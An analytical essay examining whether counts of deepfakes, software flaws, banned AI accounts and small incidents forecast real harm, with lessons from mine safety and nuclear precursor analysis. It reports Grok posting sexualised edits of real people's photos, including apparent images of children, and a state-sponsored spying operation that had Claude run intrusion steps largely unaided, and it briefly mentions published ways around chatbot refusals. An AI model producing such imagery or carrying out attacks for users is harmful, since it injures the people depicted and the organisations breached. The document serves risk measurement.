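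The Munich Security Conference says the 2024 elections are "no reason for complacency", because persuasive AI tools are improving. That is fair, since a forecast that fails one year can come true later. But anyone who repeats the forecast should say what result would count against it.

### Surveys of victims

It is easier to establish that a fake nude hurt someone than that a political deepfake changed a vote. Victims are hard to find, but surveys can reach people whose images never leave private phones.

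*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8 per cent admitted to making, sharing or viewing it, or to similar behaviour. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6 per cent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In some of the 11 countries UNICEF surveyed, the rate among children was about one in 25.

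The three surveys covered different ages, countries and periods, so the differences between them don't show a trend. As in surveys of fraud, a few wrong answers from people who were never victims can inflate the rate. In the ten-country survey, 2.2 per cent is roughly 350 people. If 1 per cent of the people who had never been victims wrongly said they had been, about 160 of the 350 would be mistakes, and the true rate would be nearer 1.2 per cent. But people can't report an image they have never heard about, so the true rate could also be higher.

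Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean millions of victims in a large country. That is much stronger evidence of widespread harm than a count of videos.

### South Korean schools

In August 2024, South Koreans learned that pupils were making sexual deepfakes of classmates and teachers and sharing them in Telegram group chats. Raza reports that the abuse affected more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and that over 80 per cent of the suspects police identified were minors.

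The education ministry's count of victims was lower. By late October, it had recorded 799 students and 31 teachers as victims that year, according to a Korea Times headline that Raza cites. Both figures could be right, because the ministry counted cases it knew about, and a girl may not know she appears in a chat group she has never seen. "Thousands" may also include adults outside schools.

The episode bears out much of what Chesney and Citron wrote about private individuals. It also fits the warning drawn from DeepNude better than the one drawn from Deeptrace's video count, because the victims were ordinary people whose classmates already had photos of them.

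### What Grok's image editing did to the numbers

The steepest rise came from a change to a single product. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to alter other people's photos with Grok, its AI chatbot. Users began asking Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to the New York Times, Grok posted about 300,000 images in the nine days before the surge and 4.4 million in the next nine days.

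The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, checked a random sample of 20,000 images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in that period, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The first figure depends much more on the definition of "sexualised", which included people in swimwear, than on chance in the sampling. It also doesn't show how many of the images altered a real person's photo without consent. The figure for children comes from about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by several thousand.

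On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying users, and within a week it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Nobody could have predicted this episode from earlier years' growth rates, because it depended on what one company chose to offer and when it chose to stop. Extrapolating from the first week of January would also have produced a badly wrong forecast.

A forecaster could have seen the risk, though. DeepNude had shown in 2019 that many people would use such a tool if it was easy to find, and X made one available to hundreds of millions of users. Forecasters needed to know who was about to make the tool easier to use, and they couldn't learn that from a count of existing deepfakes.

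### One video call and $25 million

Fraud has the opposite pattern, because a single deepfake can do a lot of harm. In early 2024, news broke that an employee of the engineering firm Arup had transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake of a colleague.

An artifact count would record this fraud as a handful of fakes, and an incident database lists it as one event. But the loss equals about 7 per cent of the deepfake fraud losses that Surfshark recorded worldwide for 2024. If the employee had phoned a colleague to check, the year's total would have been about 7 per cent lower, with the same number of attempts and the same technology.

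The 2019 census report described a forerunner of the Arup fraud. The head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to a supposed supplier after a call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany, down to the accent. The firm's insurer said the criminals had used a synthetic voice, but nobody released a recording to prove it. This unproven case was a better guide to the Arup fraud than the 14,678 videos in the census because it showed how the trick would work, though it gave no indication that the loss could be a hundred times larger.

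## Did counts of software flaws and attack tools foretell damage?

Security researchers have for years kept lists of which software flaws went on to do damage, which nobody does for deepfakes. We can therefore compare an earlier count of flaws with what attackers did next.

A *CVE* is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws. More than 400 organisations, many of them software companies, can add entries. An entry records that a flaw exists, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. A *known exploited vulnerability* (KEV) is a flaw that attackers have used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the official KEV list. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compiles a longer list, which it uses in its report *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

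A count of KEVs is closer to measuring harm than a count of CVEs. But as Hinton (2026) points out in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, it still counts flaws, not attacks or victims. A flaw that one criminal used once adds as much to the count as a flaw used in attacks that closed hospitals.

### Which signals came before attacks

Many companies decide which flaws to fix first by severity, a score from 0 to 10 for how much damage an attack could do. Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested this approach in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*. They borrowed a method from doctors, who linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s by comparing cancer patients with similar people who didn't have cancer. Allodi and Massacci compared flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws that attackers apparently hadn't, and looked for warning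 signs more common in the first group.

Fixing flaws because they had high severity scores was no better than picking flaws at random. Published demonstration code, which shows how an attack could work, was a better sign of attacks. The best sign was that criminals were selling one another a tool that used the flaw. This makes sense, because someone who buys a tool presumably intends to use it, whereas severity only describes what an attacker could do.

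The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) combines many such signs. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a new score for every CVE each day. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes the score as a modelled probability of exploitation within 30 days. The model uses records of past attacks to identify features that exploited flaws had in common, such as the software's maker, the flaw's age and whether demonstration code was available.

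FIRST can check these forecasts by taking the scores from one day, waiting 30 days and seeing which flaws attackers exploited. *Efficiency* is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited, and *coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that had been flagged. FIRST's test from October 2023 included 139,473 flaws, and attackers exploited 3,852 of them within 30 days.

| Rule for flagging a flaw | Flagged | Used by attackers | Efficiency | Coverage |
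|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65% | 63% |

Picking flaws at random would have given an efficiency of 2.8 per cent, so picking them by severity was only slightly better than chance. The EPSS rule was far more efficient and flagged less than a twentieth as many flaws, but it missed more than a third of the flaws that attackers used.

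This record is much better than that of any forecast about deepfakes, but the test is easier than it looks. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found first evidence of exploitation for only 884 flaws in all of 2025, so most of the 3,852 flaws that attackers used in a single month were probably ones they had used before. Predicting that criminals will keep using a flaw is useful, but easier than predicting the first attack.

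A low score also doesn't mean that a flaw is safe. Network Incidents' *Exploited network-gear CVEs from CISA's KEV* lists two flaws with EPSS scores of only 2.2 and 3.1 per cent that CISA confirmed as exploited in November 2026. The model may still be accurate on average, because it predicts that attackers will exploit about 20 of every 1,000 flaws with a score of 2 per cent. But a company that fixed only flaws scoring above 10 per cent would have left both of these open. EPSS also forecasts only whether attackers will exploit a flaw, not how much damage they will do.

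### One leaked tool in 2017

In early 2017, the US National Security Agency had a tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. Microsoft released a fix in March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, criminals or spies used it to spread the ransomware WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public health services.

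NotPetya followed in June. It entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread with the help of the same leaked tool. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, about half of all the losses people reported to the FBI for 2025.

The flaw behind the leaked tool has one entry in the CVE catalogue, among about 14,700 for 2017. The total had risen from about 6,500 the year before, partly because more organisations had begun to issue entries. A forecast of damage based on that rise would have seemed correct. But the total rose again in 2018, to about 16,500, and no attack on the same scale followed.

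A few facts about the flaw that WannaCry exploited would have been a better warning than the counts. By mid-April 2017, four weeks before WannaCry, a working tool for exploiting the flaw was public, many computers still lacked the fix, and an attack could spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Even a count of computers without the fix would have understated the danger from NotPetya, which also stole passwords and used them to reach computers that had the fix.

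### The surge of 2026

In February 2026, FIRST forecast 43,757 new CVEs for the year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised the forecast to 65,632 in May. The actual number had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). The previous record was 48,185, set in 2025 (Trend Micro, 2026).

Much of the early rise came from a change in record-keeping. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, issued 785 CVEs in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Gamblin explains that GitHub was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already published under its own numbering system. VulnCheck, which also issues CVEs, went from 26 to 837. However, *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli describing "a systemic shift" in how people report flaws, with no single person or project behind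 it. GitHub could have been clearing a backlog while also receiving more new reports.

By autumn, AI was clearly finding many software flaws. Microsoft published about 100 a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post by security researchers at Cisco Talos. When Talos counted, attackers had used three of the September flaws and one from October. Hinton reports that Talos credits AI models that search decades of old code, and expects the surge to end when that code runs out. Something similar happened with an earlier type of flaw, which researchers first recognised in 2000 and found in growing numbers until 2005.

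Several researchers concluded from the first months of 2026 that the surge in new software flaws was mostly harmless. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, summarized FIRST's update in *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). According to that summary, the number of new flaws had increased sharply, but the number that attackers had used or probably would use was largely flat.

The analysis behind this covers only two of the many issuers of CVEs, GitHub and VulnCheck, and GitHub's entries include many minor flaws in small pieces of shared code. Gamblin estimated that less than 1 per cent of new CVEs from the two would be "actionable", meaning on CISA's list or with an EPSS score above 10 per cent. These flaws had not yet been published, so the estimate was partly a forecast of the scores that EPSS, itself a forecasting model, would produce.

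VulnCheck reached a similar conclusion from data on actual attacks. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, new CVEs rose by 45 per cent and new KEVs by 10 per cent. The ratio of KEVs to CVEs fell to 1.4 per cent, from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3 per cent.

### Problems with the reassuring figures

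VulnCheck got its 1.4 per cent by dividing the 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using in those six months by all the flaws published in the same period, which must have been about 35,000. The result is not the chance that attackers will use a new flaw, because 30 per cent of the 495 were more than a year old. About 200 flaws joined the list within 31 days of publication, and no more than about 350 were under a year old, so attackers had used between 0.6 and 1 per cent of the new flaws by the end of June.

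The 1.3 per cent rate for AI-discovered flaws should therefore be compared with the lower range, not with the 1.4 per cent that led VulnCheck to treat it as normal. That comparison suggests that attackers used AI-discovered flaws somewhat more often than others. The difference could easily be due to chance, since 14 cases are consistent with a true rate from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Some of the AI-discovered flaws may also have been public for longer, which would have given attackers more time to use them.

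VulnCheck acknowledges that exploitation also takes time. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
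| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The share of flaws that attackers used by the end of the first month barely changed (38 per cent, then 39 per cent). But attackers used 75 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication in six months of 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. We would expect this increase if AI helped them turn published flaws into attacks more quickly, but they may also have had more new flaws to choose from.

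In both periods, most exploited flaws had been public for more than a month. If the flaws of early 2026 follow the same pattern, most attacks using them were still to come when VulnCheck published its report.

Defenders also had a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to its Mythos Preview model before the public. Attackers mostly had to use weaker models in the first half of the year. (RAND's retest, in which an AI agent completed practice attacks with almost no human help, used models that were public in April.)

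VulnCheck presents Glasswing as overhyped. Of the 23,019 findings Anthropic reported, 126 had become CVEs, and attackers had used one. Some scepticism is fair, because the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, accepted only one of the five flaws that Mythos had labelled as confirmed. But finders usually keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it, so the number of CVEs doesn't show how many findings were real. Attacks would also be rare if Glasswing was working and defenders were fixing flaws before attackers learned of them.

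VulnCheck's business may also influence its message. It sells data on which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits if customers believe that most flaws don't matter and that they need help finding the ones that do. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and its list includes many flaws that are missing from CISA's. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its own decoy computers, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

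### Exploited flaws in the second half of 2026

CISA's list of exploited flaws had grown by 13 per cent at mid-year, according to Cisco Talos (2026). *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) put the growth at 37 per cent by the end of September, while CVEs had grown by 105 per cent. Rosendahl found this fairly reassuring, because the list had also grown by 30 per cent the year before.

The autumn figures are less reassuring. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a count by a small technology firm, found that CISA added 152 flaws from August to 27 November, compared with 72 in the same months of 2025. The rates within 2026 also show an increase:

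| Period in 2026 | New CVEs per month (rough) | Additions to CISA's list per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 6,000 | 24 |
| July to September | 12,000 | 33 |
| October and most of November | 18,000 | 41 |

The rate of new CVEs tripled during the year, while the rate of newly listed exploited flaws rose by about 70 per cent. A forecast that attacks would grow in line with CVEs would have been right about the direction but far too high. Part of the rise in listed flaws could come from CISA working faster, but 71 per cent of the flaws it added in 2026 had 2026 CVE numbers, so attackers were clearly using many of the new ones.

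Other companies' figures are hard to reconcile with these. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100 per cent, more than twice the growth in CISA's list at about the same time.

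The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median was much longer, at 80 days, so the two companies are presumably looking at different sets of flaws. Rapid7 also found AI in just 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true share could be higher.

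None of these figures measures how much damage the attacks did. The closest is CISA's mark for flaws that ransomware gangs have used. CISA gave it to 28 of the flaws it added to its list in 2026 up to 27 November, and to 29 in the same period of 2025. These similar counts don't establish that ransomware got no worse. As Talos points out, attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they use the same ones against many organisations, so losses could double even if CISA added no flaws to its list.

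### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The flaws that caused the most alarm in 2026 were a pair known as PHP2Shell, found in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they looked impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team called Calif developed working attacks with some help from AI.

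The 2024 judgement may have been reasonable, but it depended on what people could do with the flaws at the time. Better AI could make other old flaws dangerous in the same way, including many that now have low scores.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released fixes on 21 October. Attackers had begun trying to use the flaws four days earlier, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks went offline anyway, presumably as a precaution. In the equation H = N × p × L, N was in the millions and p was close to zero, and much of the early cost therefore came from defence.

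The first good evidence of a successful attack came on 24 October, from three decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports Karimi's warning that the servers' set-up made the attack easier than it would be elsewhere. CISA added both flaws to its list two days later without naming any victims. The security company Dream said that attackers had taken over 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government, by a separate route.

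Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in the second week that there was still no evidence of breaches and that none of the publicly available attack code seemed to work. Sanabria also cited recent research suggesting that such code is a poor guide to whether criminals have a working attack. Allodi and Massacci, by contrast, found that published code was a useful sign. It may have become a weaker sign since 2014, perhaps because almost anyone can now produce code that looks convincing but does nothing.

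On 30 October, Whittaker wrote that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. But in late November, researchers reported another flaw that reopened the same route, according to Arghire (2026) in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction.

It is hard to say whether the counts foretold damage, because the warnings led many people to install the fixes. But the fixes can't fully explain why the attacks failed. Millions of attempts had apparently failed by the day after the fixes were released, when many servers must still have been open to attack. The difficulty of the attack probably protected those servers at first, and the warnings gave their owners time to act before anyone made the attack easier.

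CISA's list now has two entries for PHP2Shell, which has few confirmed victims, and one for the flaw exploited by the tool that spread WannaCry. Counting entries would make the PHP flaws look twice as serious as the one used to spread WannaCry.

### 832 banned accounts

Counting attack tools and techniques has similar problems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and found 482 different techniques.

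Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number that Anthropic banned in that period. They picked those with enough detail to analyse, which probably favours heavier users. The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch or who used another company's model. The number 832 therefore doesn't measure how common such misuse is.

The most common use was writing malware, which 560 of the accounts did. Almost two-thirds used AI to disguise malicious files, for example by producing variants that security software wouldn't recognise. If each variant counts as a new malware sample, the number of samples can rise steeply with no increase in attacks.

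Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute and the actual or possible impact. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27), explaining about 7 per cent of the variation. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

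Knowing many techniques may once have indicated a skilled and well-funded group, but a beginner can now ask a model for them. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a state-sponsored spying operation that broke into government and other important targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, about the same as many medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. The operation was different because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out successive steps largely without human help.

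What an account did with AI was a somewhat better sign than how many techniques it used. The 54 accounts that used AI to move between computers in a network they had already broken into had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But this could be partly circular, because the score is based on how harmful the activity looks.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The scores can't show whether attackers did more damage, because they include potential as well as actual harm. To find out whether high-scoring accounts do more damage, someone would have to trace a sample of them to their victims and add up the losses.

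## Can many small incidents warn of a rare catastrophe?

Nearly all the AI misuse on record is fraud, sexual abuse or ordinary hacking. Governments and AI companies also fear something much worse, such as an engineered disease, but there is no public record of a criminal or terrorist using AI to kill 1,000 people or more. Anyone estimating that risk from data has only the smaller incidents and the absence of a large one. Safety engineers have argued about the same problem since the 1930s, first over factories and later over mines, refineries and nuclear plants.

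### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 injure nobody. Many safety managers concluded that halving the small accidents would also halve the serious ones, because both had the same causes. If AI misuse worked like this, a government could judge the risk of a catastrophe by counting small incidents such as scams.

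Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's data is lost. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) reports that even those who revised Heinrich's book for a later edition had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also changed the ratio between editions without explanation, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*.

Manuele's main objection is that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In one case, a company put off replacing a worn-out gas detector and cut its maintenance staff by a third, while supervisors let people skip the gas test before entering an enclosed area. A worker went in and died. Counting minor injuries, such as cut fingers and sprained ankles, would not have revealed these problems.

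The largest test of the triangle gives it some support. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and calculated how much each additional incident at a mine in one year multiplied the odds of a death there the next year.

| One more incident of this type | Odds of a death next year multiplied by | After adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
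|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the effect disappears after adjusting for hours worked, because a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. Counts of AI misuse usually lack a comparable denominator. If AI use doubled in a country, it would probably have more scams and more would-be terrorists, even if the two were unrelated.

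The events without injuries still predicted deaths after the adjustment, while most ordinary injuries did not. That is less odd than it looks, because mines have to report events such as roof falls, gas explosions and fires even when nobody is hurt. These could easily have killed someone. A near miss therefore seems to be a better warning than a minor injury if it involves the same hazard as the feared accident. (*Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of mining data, also supports using the triangle for individual mines, with significant caveats.)

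An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had been reducing personal injuries before the explosion, and managers took the improving figures as a sign that its refineries were also safe from fires and explosions, according to the review panel, as quoted by Izundu. The two risks needed different precautions, because handrails and hard hats prevent falls and head injuries but don't stop a tank from overflowing with fuel.

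Most AI misuse has even less in common with the feared catastrophes. A teenager who makes a fake nude and a terrorist who tries to make a virus need different skills, materials and software, so a count of deepfakes is almost useless for estimating the risk of a pandemic. Hacking is a better candidate for the triangle, since criminals who break into a small firm take many of the same steps they would take to attack a power company. But WannaCry and NotPetya did so much damage because they were malware that spread by itself, which most break-ins don't involve.

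### When the average year is misleading

Small incidents can also mislead when people add up their cost. Suppose that ordinary AI-enabled crime costs a country $1 billion a year, and that each year there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss per year is:

$1 billion + (0.01 × $1 trillion) = $11 billion

An economist who doesn't know these numbers might try to estimate the expected loss by averaging the losses over ten years.

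| Catastrophes in ten years | Chance | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | $1 billion |
| One | 9.1% | $101 billion |
| Two or more | 0.4% | $201 billion or more |

The economist's ten-year average has a nine-in-ten chance of being an eleventh of the true figure of $11 billion, and otherwise it is at least nine times too high. A longer record improves the estimate only slowly, because there is a 37 per cent chance that a century passes without a catastrophe.

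If the police halved ordinary crime, recorded losses would fall by 50 per cent in a year without a catastrophe, but the expected loss would fall by less than 5 per cent, to $10.5 billion. Trout and colleagues found that AI incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80 per cent, but they acknowledge that this ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

An economist might use the sizes of smaller losses to estimate how often catastrophic ones occur. Heavy-tailed losses often roughly follow a power law, in which the number of incidents costing more than x is proportional to x^(−α). Suppose 1,000 incidents a year cost more than $1 million each. If α is 1, about one incident a year costs more than $1 billion. If α is 1.5, an incident that large happens about once in 32 years.

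With a thousand accurately recorded losses, the economist could tell these two values apart. But the press is more likely to report large losses, which makes α look smaller than it is. The extrapolation also assumes, as Heinrich did, that the same process produces the small losses and the catastrophes.

### The rule of three

The absence of a catastrophe is also evidence, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much it can exclude. Let q be the chance of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack in any one year. If q is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of no attack in n years is (1 − q)^n. The upper limit for q, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of so clean a record:

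(1 − q)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

q ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. For ten years without an attack, it gives an upper limit of 30 per cent on the yearly chance of an attack, or 26 per cent without the approximation. So ten years without an attack don't rule out a yearly chance of about one in four.

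That is an upper limit, and the true chance could be close to zero. But the limit falls slowly. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak was 0.3 per cent in a single year, and excluding a risk that low would take about 1,000 years without one.

Ten years also overstates the length of the relevant record. The four years since ChatGPT came out give an upper limit of 53 per cent, and AI agents that can complete practice cyberattacks almost unaided have existed for even less time.

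The assumption that q stays the same fails here because AI is improving. A clean record then limits only the total expected number of attacks over the whole period, to about three. If the expected number were the same each year, the limit for each of ten years would be 0.3. If it doubled every year, the last year would account for half the total, and its limit would be 1.5 attacks, five times as high. The early years, when AI could do little, provide hardly any evidence about the latest models.

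The record also can't separate the number of attempts from their chance of success. In the equation H = N × p × L, it limits only N × p, the expected number of successful attacks. If 1,000 people had tried to use AI for mass murder and all had failed, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.3 per cent. If nobody had tried, the same record would be no evidence of how likely an attempt is to succeed.

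### How nuclear regulators measure near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has very few catastrophes to learn from. No US commercial reactor's core has been badly damaged since Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC responded to that accident by setting up a programme to study precursors, events that could have led to core damage but didn't. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works.

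The law requires plants to report certain failures. For each serious one, analysts enter everything that was broken or switched off at the time into a computer model of that plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000.

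Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of failing. If both fail, the operators have a 1 in 100 chance of not restoring power in time. Assuming these failures are independent, the chance of core damage is:

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 1 in 40,000

If one generator was already out for repair, it is:

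1/20 × 1/100 = 1 in 2,000

An incident database would count one power cut in each case, but the second brought the plant 20 times as close to disaster.

Real precursors differ even more in risk. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts examined 24 of the events more closely and found nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. Over the decade to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times the average of the other 72.

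In 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. The NRC estimates that it had a 40 per cent chance of ending in core damage, the highest probability on its list of significant precursors.

The list allows a rough check on the method. The probabilities for all significant precursors since 1973 add up to about 1.0, so we would expect about one accident, and there was one, at Three Mile Island. This is weak support, because one accident would also be unsurprising if the true expected number were 0.3 or 3. Events before 1980 contribute about 0.96 to the total and events since then only 0.06, a fall that the accident record alone could not show, although better models may explain part of it.

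The most useful warning can still get a low score. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core partly melted. The NRC, which could only score the Davis-Besse event afterwards, gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the lowest on the list. Reading the description of the 1977 event would have revealed more about the coming accident than ranking events by score.

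### What a precursor programme for AI misuse would need

An equivalent programme for AI misuse would first need reports of failed and interrupted attempts, which companies now publish only when they choose to. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that other security-critical sectors count near misses as incidents. It proposes testing each AI event against the developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For example, if a model helps a novice to design and spread malware, the event weakens the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even if the malware hurts no one.

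Analysts would then need to know which safeguards remained and how likely each was to fail. Suppose an AI company bans two users for asking about dangerous viruses. One is a teenager with no laboratory, and the other is a trained biologist who has a laboratory and has already ordered materials. If the chance of mass deaths was 1 in 10 million for the teenager and 1 in 1,000 for the biologist, the second case was as dangerous as 10,000 of the first. But the company may have seen only similar questions from both. The supplier knows about the order, and the police may know that the biologist has made threats, so no single organisation could calculate the risk.

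The programme would also have to look for safeguards that failed at the same time. NRC analysts search a plant's other reports for equipment that was also out of action. The AI equivalent might be that someone published a way to get past a chatbot's refusals in the same month that a supplier's screening software was down.

Current data on AI incidents falls far short of this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage, and notes that collecting them doesn't reduce risk by itself. One experiment it cites used language models to suggest causes of incidents from written reports and arrange those causes in fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that together produce an accident. A fault tree shows which safeguards matter, but someone still has to estimate how often each one fails.

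Deliberate misuse may also be harder to model than equipment failures at a power station, because an attacker can look for the weakest safeguard and try again after a failure. The NRC's precursor programme, the best example of this method, leaves out security-related reports, so it has not had to account for people who want the safeguards to fail.

### What does an empty record show?

There is a good case for lowering estimates of the risk of catastrophic misuse as years pass without a catastrophe, because each such year is evidence that the risk is lower. Many people have had access to capable chatbots since late 2022, and some of them certainly wished to do harm. If AI had made mass murder easy, somebody would probably have succeeded by now, or failed in a way that the police noticed.

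Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of an attack is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of ten years without an attack is 35 per cent if the higher figure is right and 99 per cent if the lower one is. After ten such years, this person should therefore lower the probability that the higher figure is right from 50 per cent to 26 per cent.

However, the record can't settle disagreements about smaller risks. If the risk is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, ten years without a catastrophe lower the chance that the higher figure is right only from 50 to 48 per cent. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, those two figures mean expected losses of $10 billion or $1 billion a year, so a government would still not know how much to spend on prevention. Both calculations also assume a constant risk, which gives far too much weight to the years before capable AI.

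Years without a serious accident can also make people careless. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which investigated BP's safety culture after the Texas City explosion, warned that such periods may breed complacency and that people "can forget to be afraid". An AI company that relaxed its safeguards because nobody had yet used its models to kill would be raising the risk, since those safeguards may have helped prevent such deaths.

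The record so far is good evidence against predictions that AI-enabled massacres would be frequent by now, but it does little to show that the risk is negligible. A failed attack could change estimates of the risk more than another year without an attack would. Investigators could find out how far the attacker got, what the AI contributed, and whether the plan failed because a chatbot refused to help, a supplier became suspicious, or the attacker couldn't do the laboratory work.

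## What should be tracked as new dangerous capabilities appear?

AI companies test what a new model can do before they release it, and several governments now want to know when a model does serious damage. There is much less information about the steps in between, such as how many criminals try to use AI for a particular crime and how often they succeed.

| Data | Who collects it | What it measures |
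|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and expert testing | AI companies, government institutes | Capability |
| Uplift trials | AI companies, governments, nonprofits | Effect of AI on success, in an experiment |
| Banned accounts | AI companies | Attempts that the company noticed |
| Exploited software flaws | CISA, security companies | Flaws that attackers have used |
| Serious incident reports | The EU, California, and New York from 2027 | Mostly realized harm |
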